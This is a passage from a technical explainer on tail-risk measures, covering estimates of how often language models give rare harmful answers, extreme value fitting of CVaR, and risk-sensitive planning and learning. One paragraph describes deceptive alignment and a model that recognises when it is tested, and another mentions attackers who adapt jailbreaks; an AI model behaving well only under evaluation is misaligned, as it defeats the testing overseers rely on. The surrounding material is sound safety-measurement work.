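Judge errors could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to answer 63 percent of the requests harmfully at least once. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, because even if every flagged answer from that model were a mistake, the error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. If the error rate were that low on every model, judge errors would not explain the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

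To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from a version of each model that is more prone to fail, then weighted those answers to estimate the original model's failure probabilities. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested two other faults, flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer fault. A version that fails more often is not always better, because its answers can differ so much from the original model's that the weights become erratic.

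Brute-force sampling is a weak check on the lowest probability estimates. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 samples will contain one such answer on average, but 37 percent of the time they will contain none. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers. For one request, the estimated probability for Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

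### Peaks over a threshold

*Extreme value theory* extrapolates from large losses in the sample to larger ones that have not occurred, so an engineer doesn't have to know how to provoke failures. The usual method, *peaks over threshold*, starts with a threshold $u$ that a fair number of losses exceed, and fits a curve to the excesses $X-u$. A theorem from the 1970s by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for nearly all the continuous distributions in common use, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

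$$P(X-u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how fast the tail thins out. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, which shrinks only as a power of the loss, and a negative $\xi$ means the loss has a maximum.

Let $s = P(X>u)/\alpha$, the ratio of the probability above the threshold to the tail share of interest. Setting the probability of a larger loss equal to $\alpha$ gives the VaR:

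$$\text{VaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(s^{\xi}-1\right).$$

Excesses over the VaR again follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with scale $\sigma + \xi(\text{VaR}_\alpha - u)$. Their average is that scale divided by $1-\xi$. Adding it to the VaR gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right).$$

The formula holds only when $\xi$ is below 1. At 1 or above, the average loss and the CVaR are both infinite, although the average of any actual sample is finite.

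Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs lose more than 30 minutes, and the fit gives $\sigma = 10$ and $\xi = 0.3$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, $s$ is 100 and the estimated CVaR is 186 minutes. The plug-in estimate at this level is the largest loss. If the fitted curve is right, the plug-in estimate has a standard error of about 97 minutes and is about 17 minutes too low on average, while the fitted CVaR has a standard error of about 68 minutes. The gain is modest because the fitted CVaR depends heavily on $\xi$. With the same $\sigma$, it would be 86 minutes at $\xi = 0$ and 410 minutes at $\xi = 0.5$.

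If the threshold $u$ is too low, the estimate may be biased because the generalized Pareto curve may fit only further into the tail. If $u$ is too high, few excesses remain. With 20 excesses instead of 100, the standard error of $\xi$ in this example rises from 0.13 to 0.29.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, derived a correction for the bias, which lets analysts set a lower threshold and so use more data. They compared it with the uncorrected fit and the plug-in estimate on 15 heavy-tailed distributions at $\alpha = 0.002$, simulating 1,000 data sets from each. The samples had 5,000 to 50,000 losses, so the smallest had 10 in the tail. The corrected estimate had the lowest overall error in every case except a few with 5,000 losses. The plug-in estimate often had little bias but varied much more between samples.

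Their confidence intervals were less dependable. Most of the 95 percent intervals contained the true CVaR nearly 95 percent of the time, but for one distribution they contained it only 73 percent of the time, even with 50,000 losses. That distribution's tail approaches the generalized Pareto shape very slowly. An engineer with real data would not know whether the losses came from such a distribution.

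### Training a policy on the fitted tail

Davar and colleagues used the fitted CVaR to train policies. Their algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, picks a threshold and calculates the CVaR from the fit. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, runs another batch and recalculates the CVaR to find which changes reduce it. Reusing the random numbers and threshold keeps chance differences between batches from hiding the effect of a small change.

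Nobody can inspect the threshold at every training step, so the algorithm chooses it using a series of goodness-of-fit tests. If no candidate threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm uses the plug-in estimate instead. Davar and colleagues report that the algorithm outperformed methods based on the plug-in estimate in simulations and in hedging a financial option.

A separate batch for each parameter is affordable for a policy with a handful of parameters, but not for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin therefore calculate the effect of all the parameters at once, by differentiating the fitted CVaR directly. They estimate the shape and scale from the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses:

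$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma = \bar Y\,(1-\hat\xi).$$

These formulas are easy to differentiate, but $\hat\xi$ is always below one half, however large the losses in the sample. If the true shape parameter is 0.7, the method will understate how heavy the tail is.

In their first experiment, the loss follows a generalized Pareto distribution with $\xi = 0.4$, and two parameters determine its scale. The correct answer is known to be $(2, -1)$, where the scale is smallest. Starting from $(4, -3)$, with 2,000 simulated losses per step and $\alpha = 0.01$, the method reached about $(1.99, -0.99)$ after 100 steps. Training on the plug-in estimate followed a similar path. The experiment shows that the method's calculation works, but not that it beats the plug-in estimate, even though the losses match the method's assumptions exactly.

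In the second, harder experiment, a neural network hedges a call option, a contract that pays out if a share priced at 100 ends above 140, by trading the share on 63 consecutive days. The share occasionally jumps upwards, which can cause a very large loss. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one network on the fitted CVaR and an otherwise identical one on the plug-in CVaR, both at $\alpha = 0.001$. They compared the networks' hedging losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1 percent with the highest option payouts.

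| Hedging loss | Plug-in CVaR | Fitted CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary paths, maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The mean loss on extreme paths fell by 43 percent, and an advantage of this kind persisted with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. Extreme paths are so rare that the improvement changes the overall average by less than 0.01.

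In four repeated training runs, the fitted objective reduced the CVaR faster at first and with less variation between runs, but after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data, the two methods had similar CVaRs on held-out paths. Both methods were trained to reduce CVaR at this level, so the fitted objective's final advantage appears only on paths selected by the option's payout, not on those with each network's own worst losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

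### From tested queries to untested ones

Extreme value theory can also extrapolate across the queries that users send to a language model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each query an *elicitation probability* $q$, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produced a bad answer in testing may still have a small but nonzero $q$, and some of the many queries sent after release will have a larger $q$.

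The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set and converts each probability $q$ into a score, $-\log(-\log q)$. It then fits a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score, and extends the line to rarer queries. The line implies that $-\log q$ for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a $q$ of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast $q$ for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about 0.017.

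Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data.

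The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers, because it takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

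Angell and colleagues used a simpler forecast, which was possible because their estimates needed less computation. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. They had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, put 30 percent of the resulting 7,725 queries in a test set, and accurately predicted the risk of the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both sets, and the result applies to new wordings more than to new kinds of request. The formula also gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest probability in the test set, a limit that the fitted line of Jones and colleagues does not have.

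For closed models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and creates variations of them whose responses are at least as severe. It then raises the severity threshold and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, and after three stages 40 percent of the current set reach the target severity, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.4$, or 0.0004.

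The program needs only the model's responses. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for extremely long answers in all of the models and for endless repetition in the open ones. The program could produce an estimate from as few as 200 queries. Both behaviours come in degrees, so it can approach them gradually. The prompts come from a mathematical construction rather than from users, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use.

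### Failures of a new kind

All these estimates assume that future failures will resemble the ones in the sample, or at least arise in a way that the sample reveals. Peaks over threshold, for example, needs near misses, and Policy B produces none because it loses either 0 or 500 minutes.

Near misses can also mislead when their cause differs from that of the worst failures. Suppose a robot's delays come from traffic and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, but once in 10,000 runs it falls into a canal and loses 5,000 minutes. In 1,000 runs there is a 90 percent chance that the robot never falls in, and the generalized Pareto distribution then fits the traffic delays perfectly. At $\alpha = 0.001$ the fitted CVaR is about 79 minutes, while the true value is about 572. No goodness-of-fit test on those runs can detect the problem, because the data include no falls.

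Angell and colleagues found that a language model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer can differ greatly even between requests with the same meaning. Rewording one request raised the estimate for Phi-4 from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. They checked such differences by direct sampling on 100 requests. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests, compared with 61 percent when each was replaced by the riskiest of its 25 rewordings. A very low estimate for one wording therefore gives little assurance about other wordings.

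Users also change their queries based on what works. Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in testing, and do not study attackers who adapt. If one jailbreak attempt in 100,000 succeeds and its author publishes it, the next 100,000 attempts will not come from the same distribution.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which compares estimation methods on small models, starts from the concern that a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more likely. The Alignment Research Center's post about that work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, presents such estimates as a possible defence against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. A model that could recognise when it was being tested would be the hardest case for any method that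 extrapolates from test results.

The $3/n$ rule does not require a curve or near misses, but it too covers only the conditions of the test. An engineer can adjust it for new conditions if no kind of run becomes more than $k$ times as likely after release. The upper limit on the failure rate is then $3k/n$, which is 6 percent for 1,000 clean runs and $k = 20$. This adjustment does not cover failures that cannot occur under the test conditions, however large $k$ is.

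## Why is risk hard to plan for over many steps?

A robot that makes 20 decisions, with two options each time, has about a million possible sequences of actions. It has far more possible plans if each decision can depend on what has happened so far. Planners avoid checking them one by one by working backwards from the end, a method called *dynamic programming*. For the average loss, the planner first finds the best action in every state at the last step and records the average loss that results. One step earlier, the planner adds each action's immediate loss to the recorded figures for the states it can lead to, and again keeps the best action. If $V_t(s)$ is the lowest average loss from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards, then

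$$V_t(s) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[c + V_{t+1}(S')\big],$$

where $c$ is the immediate loss from action $a$ and $S'$ is the next state. This is the *Bellman equation*. The planner solves it once for each state and step, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The method relies on the *tower property* of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X \mid S]\big].$$

CVaR, unlike an average, can't be computed in stages, first within each state $S$ and then across states. A single number therefore can't summarize everything that might follow a state.

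### A plan the agent will want to drop

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$. With probability 0.25, the agent loses 10 immediately. Otherwise it chooses between a sure loss of 3 and a gamble that loses 5 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8.

| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Sure loss | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| At the choice | 3 | 2.6 |

At the start, the worst half of outcomes includes the whole 25 percent chance of losing 10. If the agent plans to take the sure loss, the rest of that half is a 25 percent chance of losing 3, and the average loss is 6.5. If it plans to gamble, the rest is a 15 percent chance of losing 5 and a 10 percent chance of losing 1, and the average loss is 6.7. Once the agent reaches the choice, it has avoided the loss of 10. The worst half of the gamble is then a 20 percent chance of losing 5 and a 30 percent chance of losing 1, for an average loss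 of 2.6, which is less than the sure loss of 3.

So an agent that plans to take the sure loss will prefer the gamble when it reaches the choice, even though nothing has happened that it hadn't planned for. Working backwards also gives the wrong answer, because the planner would record the gamble's 2.6 at the choice, combine it with the loss of 10, and get 6.3, which is not the CVaR of either plan.

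The two calculations disagree because they use different parts of the tail. Viewed from the start, the loss of 10 fills half of the tail, so the other half covers only the worst third of what can happen after the choice. At $\alpha = 1/3$, the gamble has a CVaR of 3.4, so the sure loss is still better. The agent's preference reverses only because it goes back to $\alpha = 0.5$.

Shapiro and Li call a policy *time consistent* if it is optimal at the start and stays optimal at every later stage, given what has happened by then. They stress that this depends on the risk measures used at the later stages. The natural choice is later measures that combine to give the original one, as averages do. But among coherent measures that depend only on the loss distribution, just the average and the worst case can be split into later measures of the same kind.

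A designer therefore has to decide what the risk measure applies to. *Static risk* applies it once to the total loss of the episode, which is usually what an operator cares about. *Nested risk* applies it at every step to the risk of what follows. Static CVaR is easier to interpret but needs a more complicated planning method.

### Adding the loss so far to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) solved the static problem using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold $\eta$, the task is to find the policy with the lowest average overshoot, $\mathbb{E}[(X-\eta)_+]$. This is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming works if the agent also tracks its losses so far.

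*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* describes the extra variable as a budget. It starts at $\eta$, and each loss reduces it. If $W_t(s,b)$ is the lowest average overshoot from state $s$ with budget $b$ left, then

$$W_t(s,b) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(S',\, b-c)\big],$$

and after the last step the overshoot is $-b$ if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The lowest achievable CVaR is the minimum over $\eta$ of $\eta + W_1(s_1,\eta)/\alpha$, where $s_1$ is the starting state.

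In the example, the best starting budget is 3. An agent that reaches the choice still has a budget of 3, so the sure loss causes no overshoot, while the gamble has an average overshoot of $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. The agent takes the sure loss, and the CVaR is 6.5. It keeps to the original plan because it still measures losses against the budget chosen at the start.

As with policies A and B, a search that only moves downhill can stop at the wrong threshold. Here the expression also has a local minimum of 6.7 at a budget of 1, where the agent would gamble.

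The resulting policy can behave oddly. When losses are never negative, an agent that has exceeded its budget minimises the average remaining loss, because every further minute lost adds a minute of overshoot. An agent whose budget is larger than anything it could still lose is indifferent between all its options, including wasteful ones. Adding the average loss to the objective breaks these ties.

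The main drawback is that the planning problem becomes much larger. If total losses are whole minutes from 0 to 500, a task with 1,000 states becomes one with about 500,000 combinations of state and budget. When losses are continuous, the planner must round them. Hau and colleagues note that several researchers considered the approach inefficient for this reason and looked for another variable to track.

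### Tracking a changing tail level

In the example, the correct tail level when the choice was made was one third instead of one half. Chow and colleagues (2015) proposed making the current tail level part of the state. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than an accumulated loss. A single calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level.

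Their method builds on a formula by Pflug and Pichler (2016), which splits the worst-case reweighting behind CVaR into steps. If the next state is $s$ with probability $p_s$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_q \sum_s q_s\, \text{CVaR}_{\alpha q_s/p_s}(X \mid s),$$

where the adversary's probabilities $q_s$ add up to 1 and none exceeds $p_s/\alpha$. If the adversary doubles a state's probability, the tail level there doubles too. Over several steps, the current level is the starting level times all the factors so far, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* writes it.

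When the plan is to gamble, the adversary raises the probability of losing 10 from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers the probability of reaching the choice from 0.75 to 0.5. The level at the choice becomes $0.5 \times 0.5/0.75 = 1/3$, which gives the correct CVaR of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 3.4 = 6.7$.

This formula holds for a fixed policy. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action separately for each state and tail level, which changes the order of moves. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary picks the probabilities. In their method, the adversary moves first, and the agent learns the adversary's choice from the tail level.

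Hau and colleagues found a small example, again with $\alpha = 0.5$, in which the order matters. A fair coin puts the agent in one of two states. In state 2 it gains 10. In state 1 it can decline a gamble, for a loss of 0, or accept it and lose 50 with probability 0.4 or gain 100 with probability 0.6. The table shows the adversary's result for three of its possible choices, with gains shown as negative losses.

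| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Agent declines | Agent gambles | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

If the agent commits to declining, the adversary picks the last row and the CVaR is 0. If the agent commits to gambling, the adversary picks the top row and the CVaR is 14, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The method by Chow and colleagues instead lets the agent take the better action in each row. The adversary's best choice is then the middle row, and the method reports a CVaR of −4, which no policy achieves. The two actions also tie in the middle row, so the method may return the gamble, whose actual CVaR is 14.

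A finer grid of tail levels doesn't help, because the error is in the equation itself. Knowing the adversary's move can only help the agent, so the reported CVaR can be lower than the best achievable one but never higher. This is the worse direction for a safety tool, because it makes the risk look smaller than it is.

Chow and colleagues had published a proof of optimality that others relied on for years. Hau and colleagues list six papers, including *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, that claimed or conjectured optimality results their example refutes. They also note that engineers had applied such an algorithm to motion planning for automated vehicles. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, published the same year, repeats the original claim in its survey of earlier work, but its own algorithm uses the budget and is unaffected.

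The mistake probably lasted because, as Hau and colleagues suggest, the formula is correct for evaluating a policy, so anyone who used the method can still calculate the true CVaR of the policy it returned. A similar method does find the best policy for VaR. The VaR formula takes the most favourable split of the tail level instead of the least favourable, so the actions and the split are both chosen to get the best result, and the order of the two choices makes no difference. For EVaR, a formula that Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 fails even with a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues corrected it, but the corrected formula still cannot be used to choose actions.

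### Nested risk

Nested risk restores dynamic programming by changing the objective. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define time consistency for the measure itself. If two plans have the same loss now, and one has lower risk from the next step onwards whatever happens, it must also have lower risk now. Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that, under mild conditions, every measure with this property has the form

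$$c_1 + \rho_1\big(c_2 + \rho_2(c_3 + \dots)\big),$$

where $c_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and each $\rho_t$ is a risk measure for one step. A planner can then replace the average in the Bellman equation with $\rho_t$ and work backwards as before. When each $\rho_t$ depends only on the current state and action, the best policy needs to know only the state and the step.

In the first example, nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 6.5 for the sure loss and 6.3 for the gamble, so the agent plans to gamble and then does. But the static CVaR of that plan is 6.7, so an operator who cares about the worst half of episodes gets consistency but a worse result.

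Nested CVaR can make an agent extremely cautious over many steps. Suppose a robot crosses three icy patches, slips on each with probability 0.1, and loses 500 minutes only if it slips on all three. If it slips on the first two, it has a 10 percent chance of losing 500 minutes at the last patch, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 500 minutes. One patch earlier, a robot that has slipped once has a 10 percent chance of reaching that position, so its nested CVaR is also 500 minutes, and the same holds at the start. The probability of the loss is 1 in 1,000, and the average loss is half a minute. Static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 5 minutes, but a robot using nested CVaR would accept a guaranteed delay of up to 500 minutes to avoid the ice.

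Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent learns about the outcome. If a single random event decides the outcome, with the same probability of 1 in 1,000, nested CVaR is only 5, even though the distribution of total loss is the same in both cases. Dividing a task into shorter steps can therefore change its nested risk without changing what happens to the robot.

Nested CVaR can even be infinite for a task that is certain to end. Suppose each step takes one minute and the task ends after each step with probability 0.1, so it takes 10 minutes on average. At any $\alpha$ up to 0.9, the adversary can raise the probability of continuing from 0.9 to 1 at every step, so the task never ends. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) criticize nested measures in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* because they can be unbounded in this way and are hard to interpret.

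*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) describes nested measures as more conservative than static ones. That is true in the ice example but not in the gamble, where nested CVaR is 6.3 and static CVaR is 6.7. Static CVaR can lower the tail level after good luck, while nested CVaR always uses the same level. Nested risk best suits a designer who fears that the model may be wrong at every step, since its adversary can change the probabilities each time.

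### Why entropic risk is the exception

Entropic risk does have a tower property. By definition, $e^{\theta\,\text{Ent}_\theta(X \mid S)}$ is the average of $e^{\theta X}$ given $S$. Averaging this over $S$ gives the overall average of $e^{\theta X}$, so

$$\text{Ent}_\theta(X) = \text{Ent}_\theta\big(\text{Ent}_\theta(X \mid S)\big).$$

Static and nested entropic risk are therefore the same without discounting, and the Bellman equation becomes

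$$V_t(s) = \min_a \frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\theta(c+V_{t+1}(S'))}\Big].$$

The agent doesn't need to remember its past losses either. A past loss of $z$ multiplies every possible value of $e^{\theta X}$ by the same factor, $e^{\theta z}$, so it doesn't change which action is best.

In the first example, the agent is indifferent when $0.2e^{5\theta} + 0.8e^{\theta} = e^{3\theta}$, which gives $\theta = \log 2$, about 0.69. Below this value the agent prefers the gamble both at the start and at the choice, and above it the agent prefers the sure loss both times. The loss of 10 adds the same amount, $0.25e^{10\theta}$, to both sides of the comparison at the start, so it doesn't affect the decision.

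Howard and Matheson studied decision processes with exponential preferences in 1972, long before convex risk measures were defined. In 2006, Kupper and Schachermayer proved that among convex measures that depend only on the loss distribution, only the entropic family has this consistency over time. The family includes the average and the worst case as limits. *RASR* builds its planning method on that result. Shapiro and Li's statement about the average and the worst case covers only coherent measures, so it does not rule out entropic risk, which is not coherent between those limits.

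### What discounting changes

Discounting multiplies each later loss by another factor of $\gamma$, which is below 1. Because entropic risk depends on the scale of the losses, discounting also reduces risk aversion at later steps, so *RASR* uses a risk parameter of $\theta\gamma^t$ at step $t$, counting from zero. This gives the exact optimum, but the policy has to change over time even if the task stays the same.

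The effect can be large enough to change a robot's choice between delivery policy A, which always loses 10 minutes, and policy B, which loses 500 with probability 0.01. At $\theta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, a robot that chooses between them on every trip will take A on the first 27 trips and B on all later ones, even though the yard is equally dangerous on every trip.

Some planners instead use nested entropic risk with a fixed $\theta$, discounting the risk of what follows at each step. The best policy is then the same at every step, but the objective is no longer the entropic risk of the total discounted loss.

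Su and colleagues recommend dropping the discount factor and modelling the end of the task directly. The two approaches are equivalent for averages. If every step takes one minute, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of ending after each step both give an average total of 10 minutes. But the discounted total is exactly 10 on every run, so its entropic risk is 10 at every $\theta$. The undiscounted total varies with the length of the run, and its entropic risk is about 13.4 at $\theta = 0.05$, about 30 at $\theta = 0.1$, and infinite from about $\theta = 0.105$ upward. Using discounting to represent random endings therefore leaves out the risk of a very long episode.

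Su and colleagues prove that the best policy for a task with random endings depends only on the current state when the entropic risk stays finite. The table follows their comparison and lists the information the best policy may need under each measure.

| Measure | With discounting | Without discounting, until the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Average | State | State |
| Nested CVaR | State | State |
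| Entropic risk | State and time | State |
| EVaR | State and time | State |
| VaR and CVaR | History | History |

### Solving EVaR through entropic risk

EVaR is not time consistent. In the first example, EVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is lower for the gamble at the start (8.55, versus 8.68 for the sure loss) but lower for the sure loss at the choice (3, versus 3.99 for the gamble). CVaR's ranking reverses in the opposite direction.

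A planner can still find the best static EVaR, because the measure is a minimum over entropic risks:

$$\min_\pi \text{EVaR}_\alpha(X_\pi) = \inf_{\theta>0}\left\{\min_\pi \text{Ent}_\theta(X_\pi) + \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\},$$

where $X_\pi$ is the loss under policy $\pi$. Both operations are minimisations, so exchanging them is harmless, unlike the exchange that broke the method by Chow and colleagues. The planner solves the entropic problem by dynamic programming for a range of $\theta$ values and keeps the policy with the lowest total. In the example, the best $\theta$ is about 0.32. An agent that keeps this value will still gamble at the choice, as planned. It would switch to the sure loss only if it recalculated EVaR there at $\alpha = 0.5$.

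The range of $\theta$ needs an upper limit. *RASR* states that some $\theta$ attains the best value for any bounded loss, while Su and colleagues warn that this can fail even when the loss takes only a few values. Policy A shows that Su and colleagues are right. Its EVaR is 10, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ the expression is $10 + 3.0/\theta$, which is above 10 for every finite $\theta$. A planner can still get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but getting closer requires solving more entropic problems.

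### Tasks that never end

A power storage system or a factory machine may run for years without its operation dividing into episodes. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the loss in a single period, such as an hour, once the system has settled into its long-run pattern. For a fixed threshold, a planner can then minimise the long-run average of any loss above the threshold in each period, without tracking a budget.

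The threshold depends on the policy, which changes as the agent learns. The algorithm therefore updates the VaR estimate, the estimated value of each action, and the policy during one continuous run. It changes the policy most slowly so that the VaR estimate can keep up. Wang and colleagues prove that both estimates track their true values as the policy changes. Their guarantee for the policy is weaker. The policy converges to one that is best among similar policies, provided that it gets close enough to that one late enough in training.

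As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this measure does not account for whether failures are spread out or clustered. A power store that fails in one hour out of every 100 has the same long-run CVaR as one that fails for 100 hours in a row once every 10,000 hours, if the hourly losses are equal. A hospital could probably get through the one-hour failures on a small backup battery but would need a generator for the 100-hour outage.

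### How much data learning takes

The planning methods above assume the probabilities are known. An agent that learns them by trial and error makes poor choices along the way. Its *regret* is the difference between the CVaR of the policy it used in each episode and the lowest achievable CVaR, summed over all episodes.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* studies this for total losses between 0 and 1. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, it proves that no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than

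$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}.$$

The proof uses pairs of options that are hard to tell apart. Suppose one option fails in 5 percent of episodes and another in 4.5 percent, and each failure is a loss of 1. At $\alpha = 0.05$, their CVaRs are 1 and 0.9. Telling these failure rates apart takes on the order of 2,000 episodes, about $1/\alpha = 20$ times the 100 or so needed to detect a difference of 0.1 between two averages.

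The paper's own algorithm plans over states and remaining budgets. It lowers the estimated overshoot of actions it has rarely tried, so it tries them more often. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret grows as $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$ in general, and the regret matches the lower limit when losses are continuous and their density doesn't get too close to zero. The best earlier bound on regret was $S\sqrt{H}$ times larger, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With 100 states and 25 steps, that is a factor of 500.

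Even at the best possible rate, a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and $\alpha = 0.05$ takes about 3 million episodes to bring the average excess down to 0.05 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Because total losses are scaled to between 0 and 1, the length of the episode does not appear in these rates. For nested risk, the length can dominate the rate. Ruszczyński and Zhang measure risk as the expected value of the worst of $N$ possible next states. For policy B and $N = 2$, this is the expected value of the longer delay in two runs, 9.95 minutes, about twice the average. A program can estimate this measure without bias from small batches, which is hard for most risk measures. But their regret bound grows as $N^{H-1}$, which for $N = 2$ is 512 at 10 steps and about 524,000 at 20. The measure can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by up to $N$ at each step, much as nested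 CVaR can by up to $1/\alpha$. They prove only an upper bound, so a better algorithm or analysis might avoid some of this growth.

For nested entropic risk with discounting, exponential growth is unavoidable. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, assume a simulator that can produce a next state from any state and action. If each step's loss is between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to estimate the best achievable values within $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

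$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\theta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,e^{\theta/(1-\gamma)},$$

again ignoring logarithms. The known lower limit is the same without the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter, and also the largest possible discounted loss. The average needs only about $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ samples, with no exponential.

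At $\theta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the exponential factor is only 2.7. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 22,000, and doubling the effective horizon from 100 to 200 steps raises it to about 485 million. The previous best guarantee had twice the exponent, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the new analysis reduces the bound by a factor of about 22,000. The analysis applies to an existing algorithm, which estimates the probabilities from the samples and then plans as if the estimates were exact.

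The exponential comes from how entropic risk weighs rare losses. A loss of $L$ with probability $p$ contributes $pe^{\theta L}$ to the average inside the logarithm, so it can matter even when $p$ is as small as $e^{-\theta L}$. An agent therefore needs enough samples to see events that rare. Once the data is available, dynamic programming makes it easy to plan for entropic risk.

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records, such as past hospital treatments, cannot collect more. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that the number of records needed must also grow exponentially with $\theta/(1-\gamma)$ in the worst case. The agent needs even more records if they rarely cover the states and actions that the best policy would use. The paper's algorithm penalises actions with little data,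 which an exploring agent would favour, because it cannot try them to find out whether they are safe.

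## How is a policy trained to improve its worst episodes?

A neural network that steers a robot may have thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training adjusts them all at once by following a *gradient*, the slope of the objective with respect to each parameter. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) showed how to estimate this gradient for CVaR from sampled episodes.

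### The gradient of the tail

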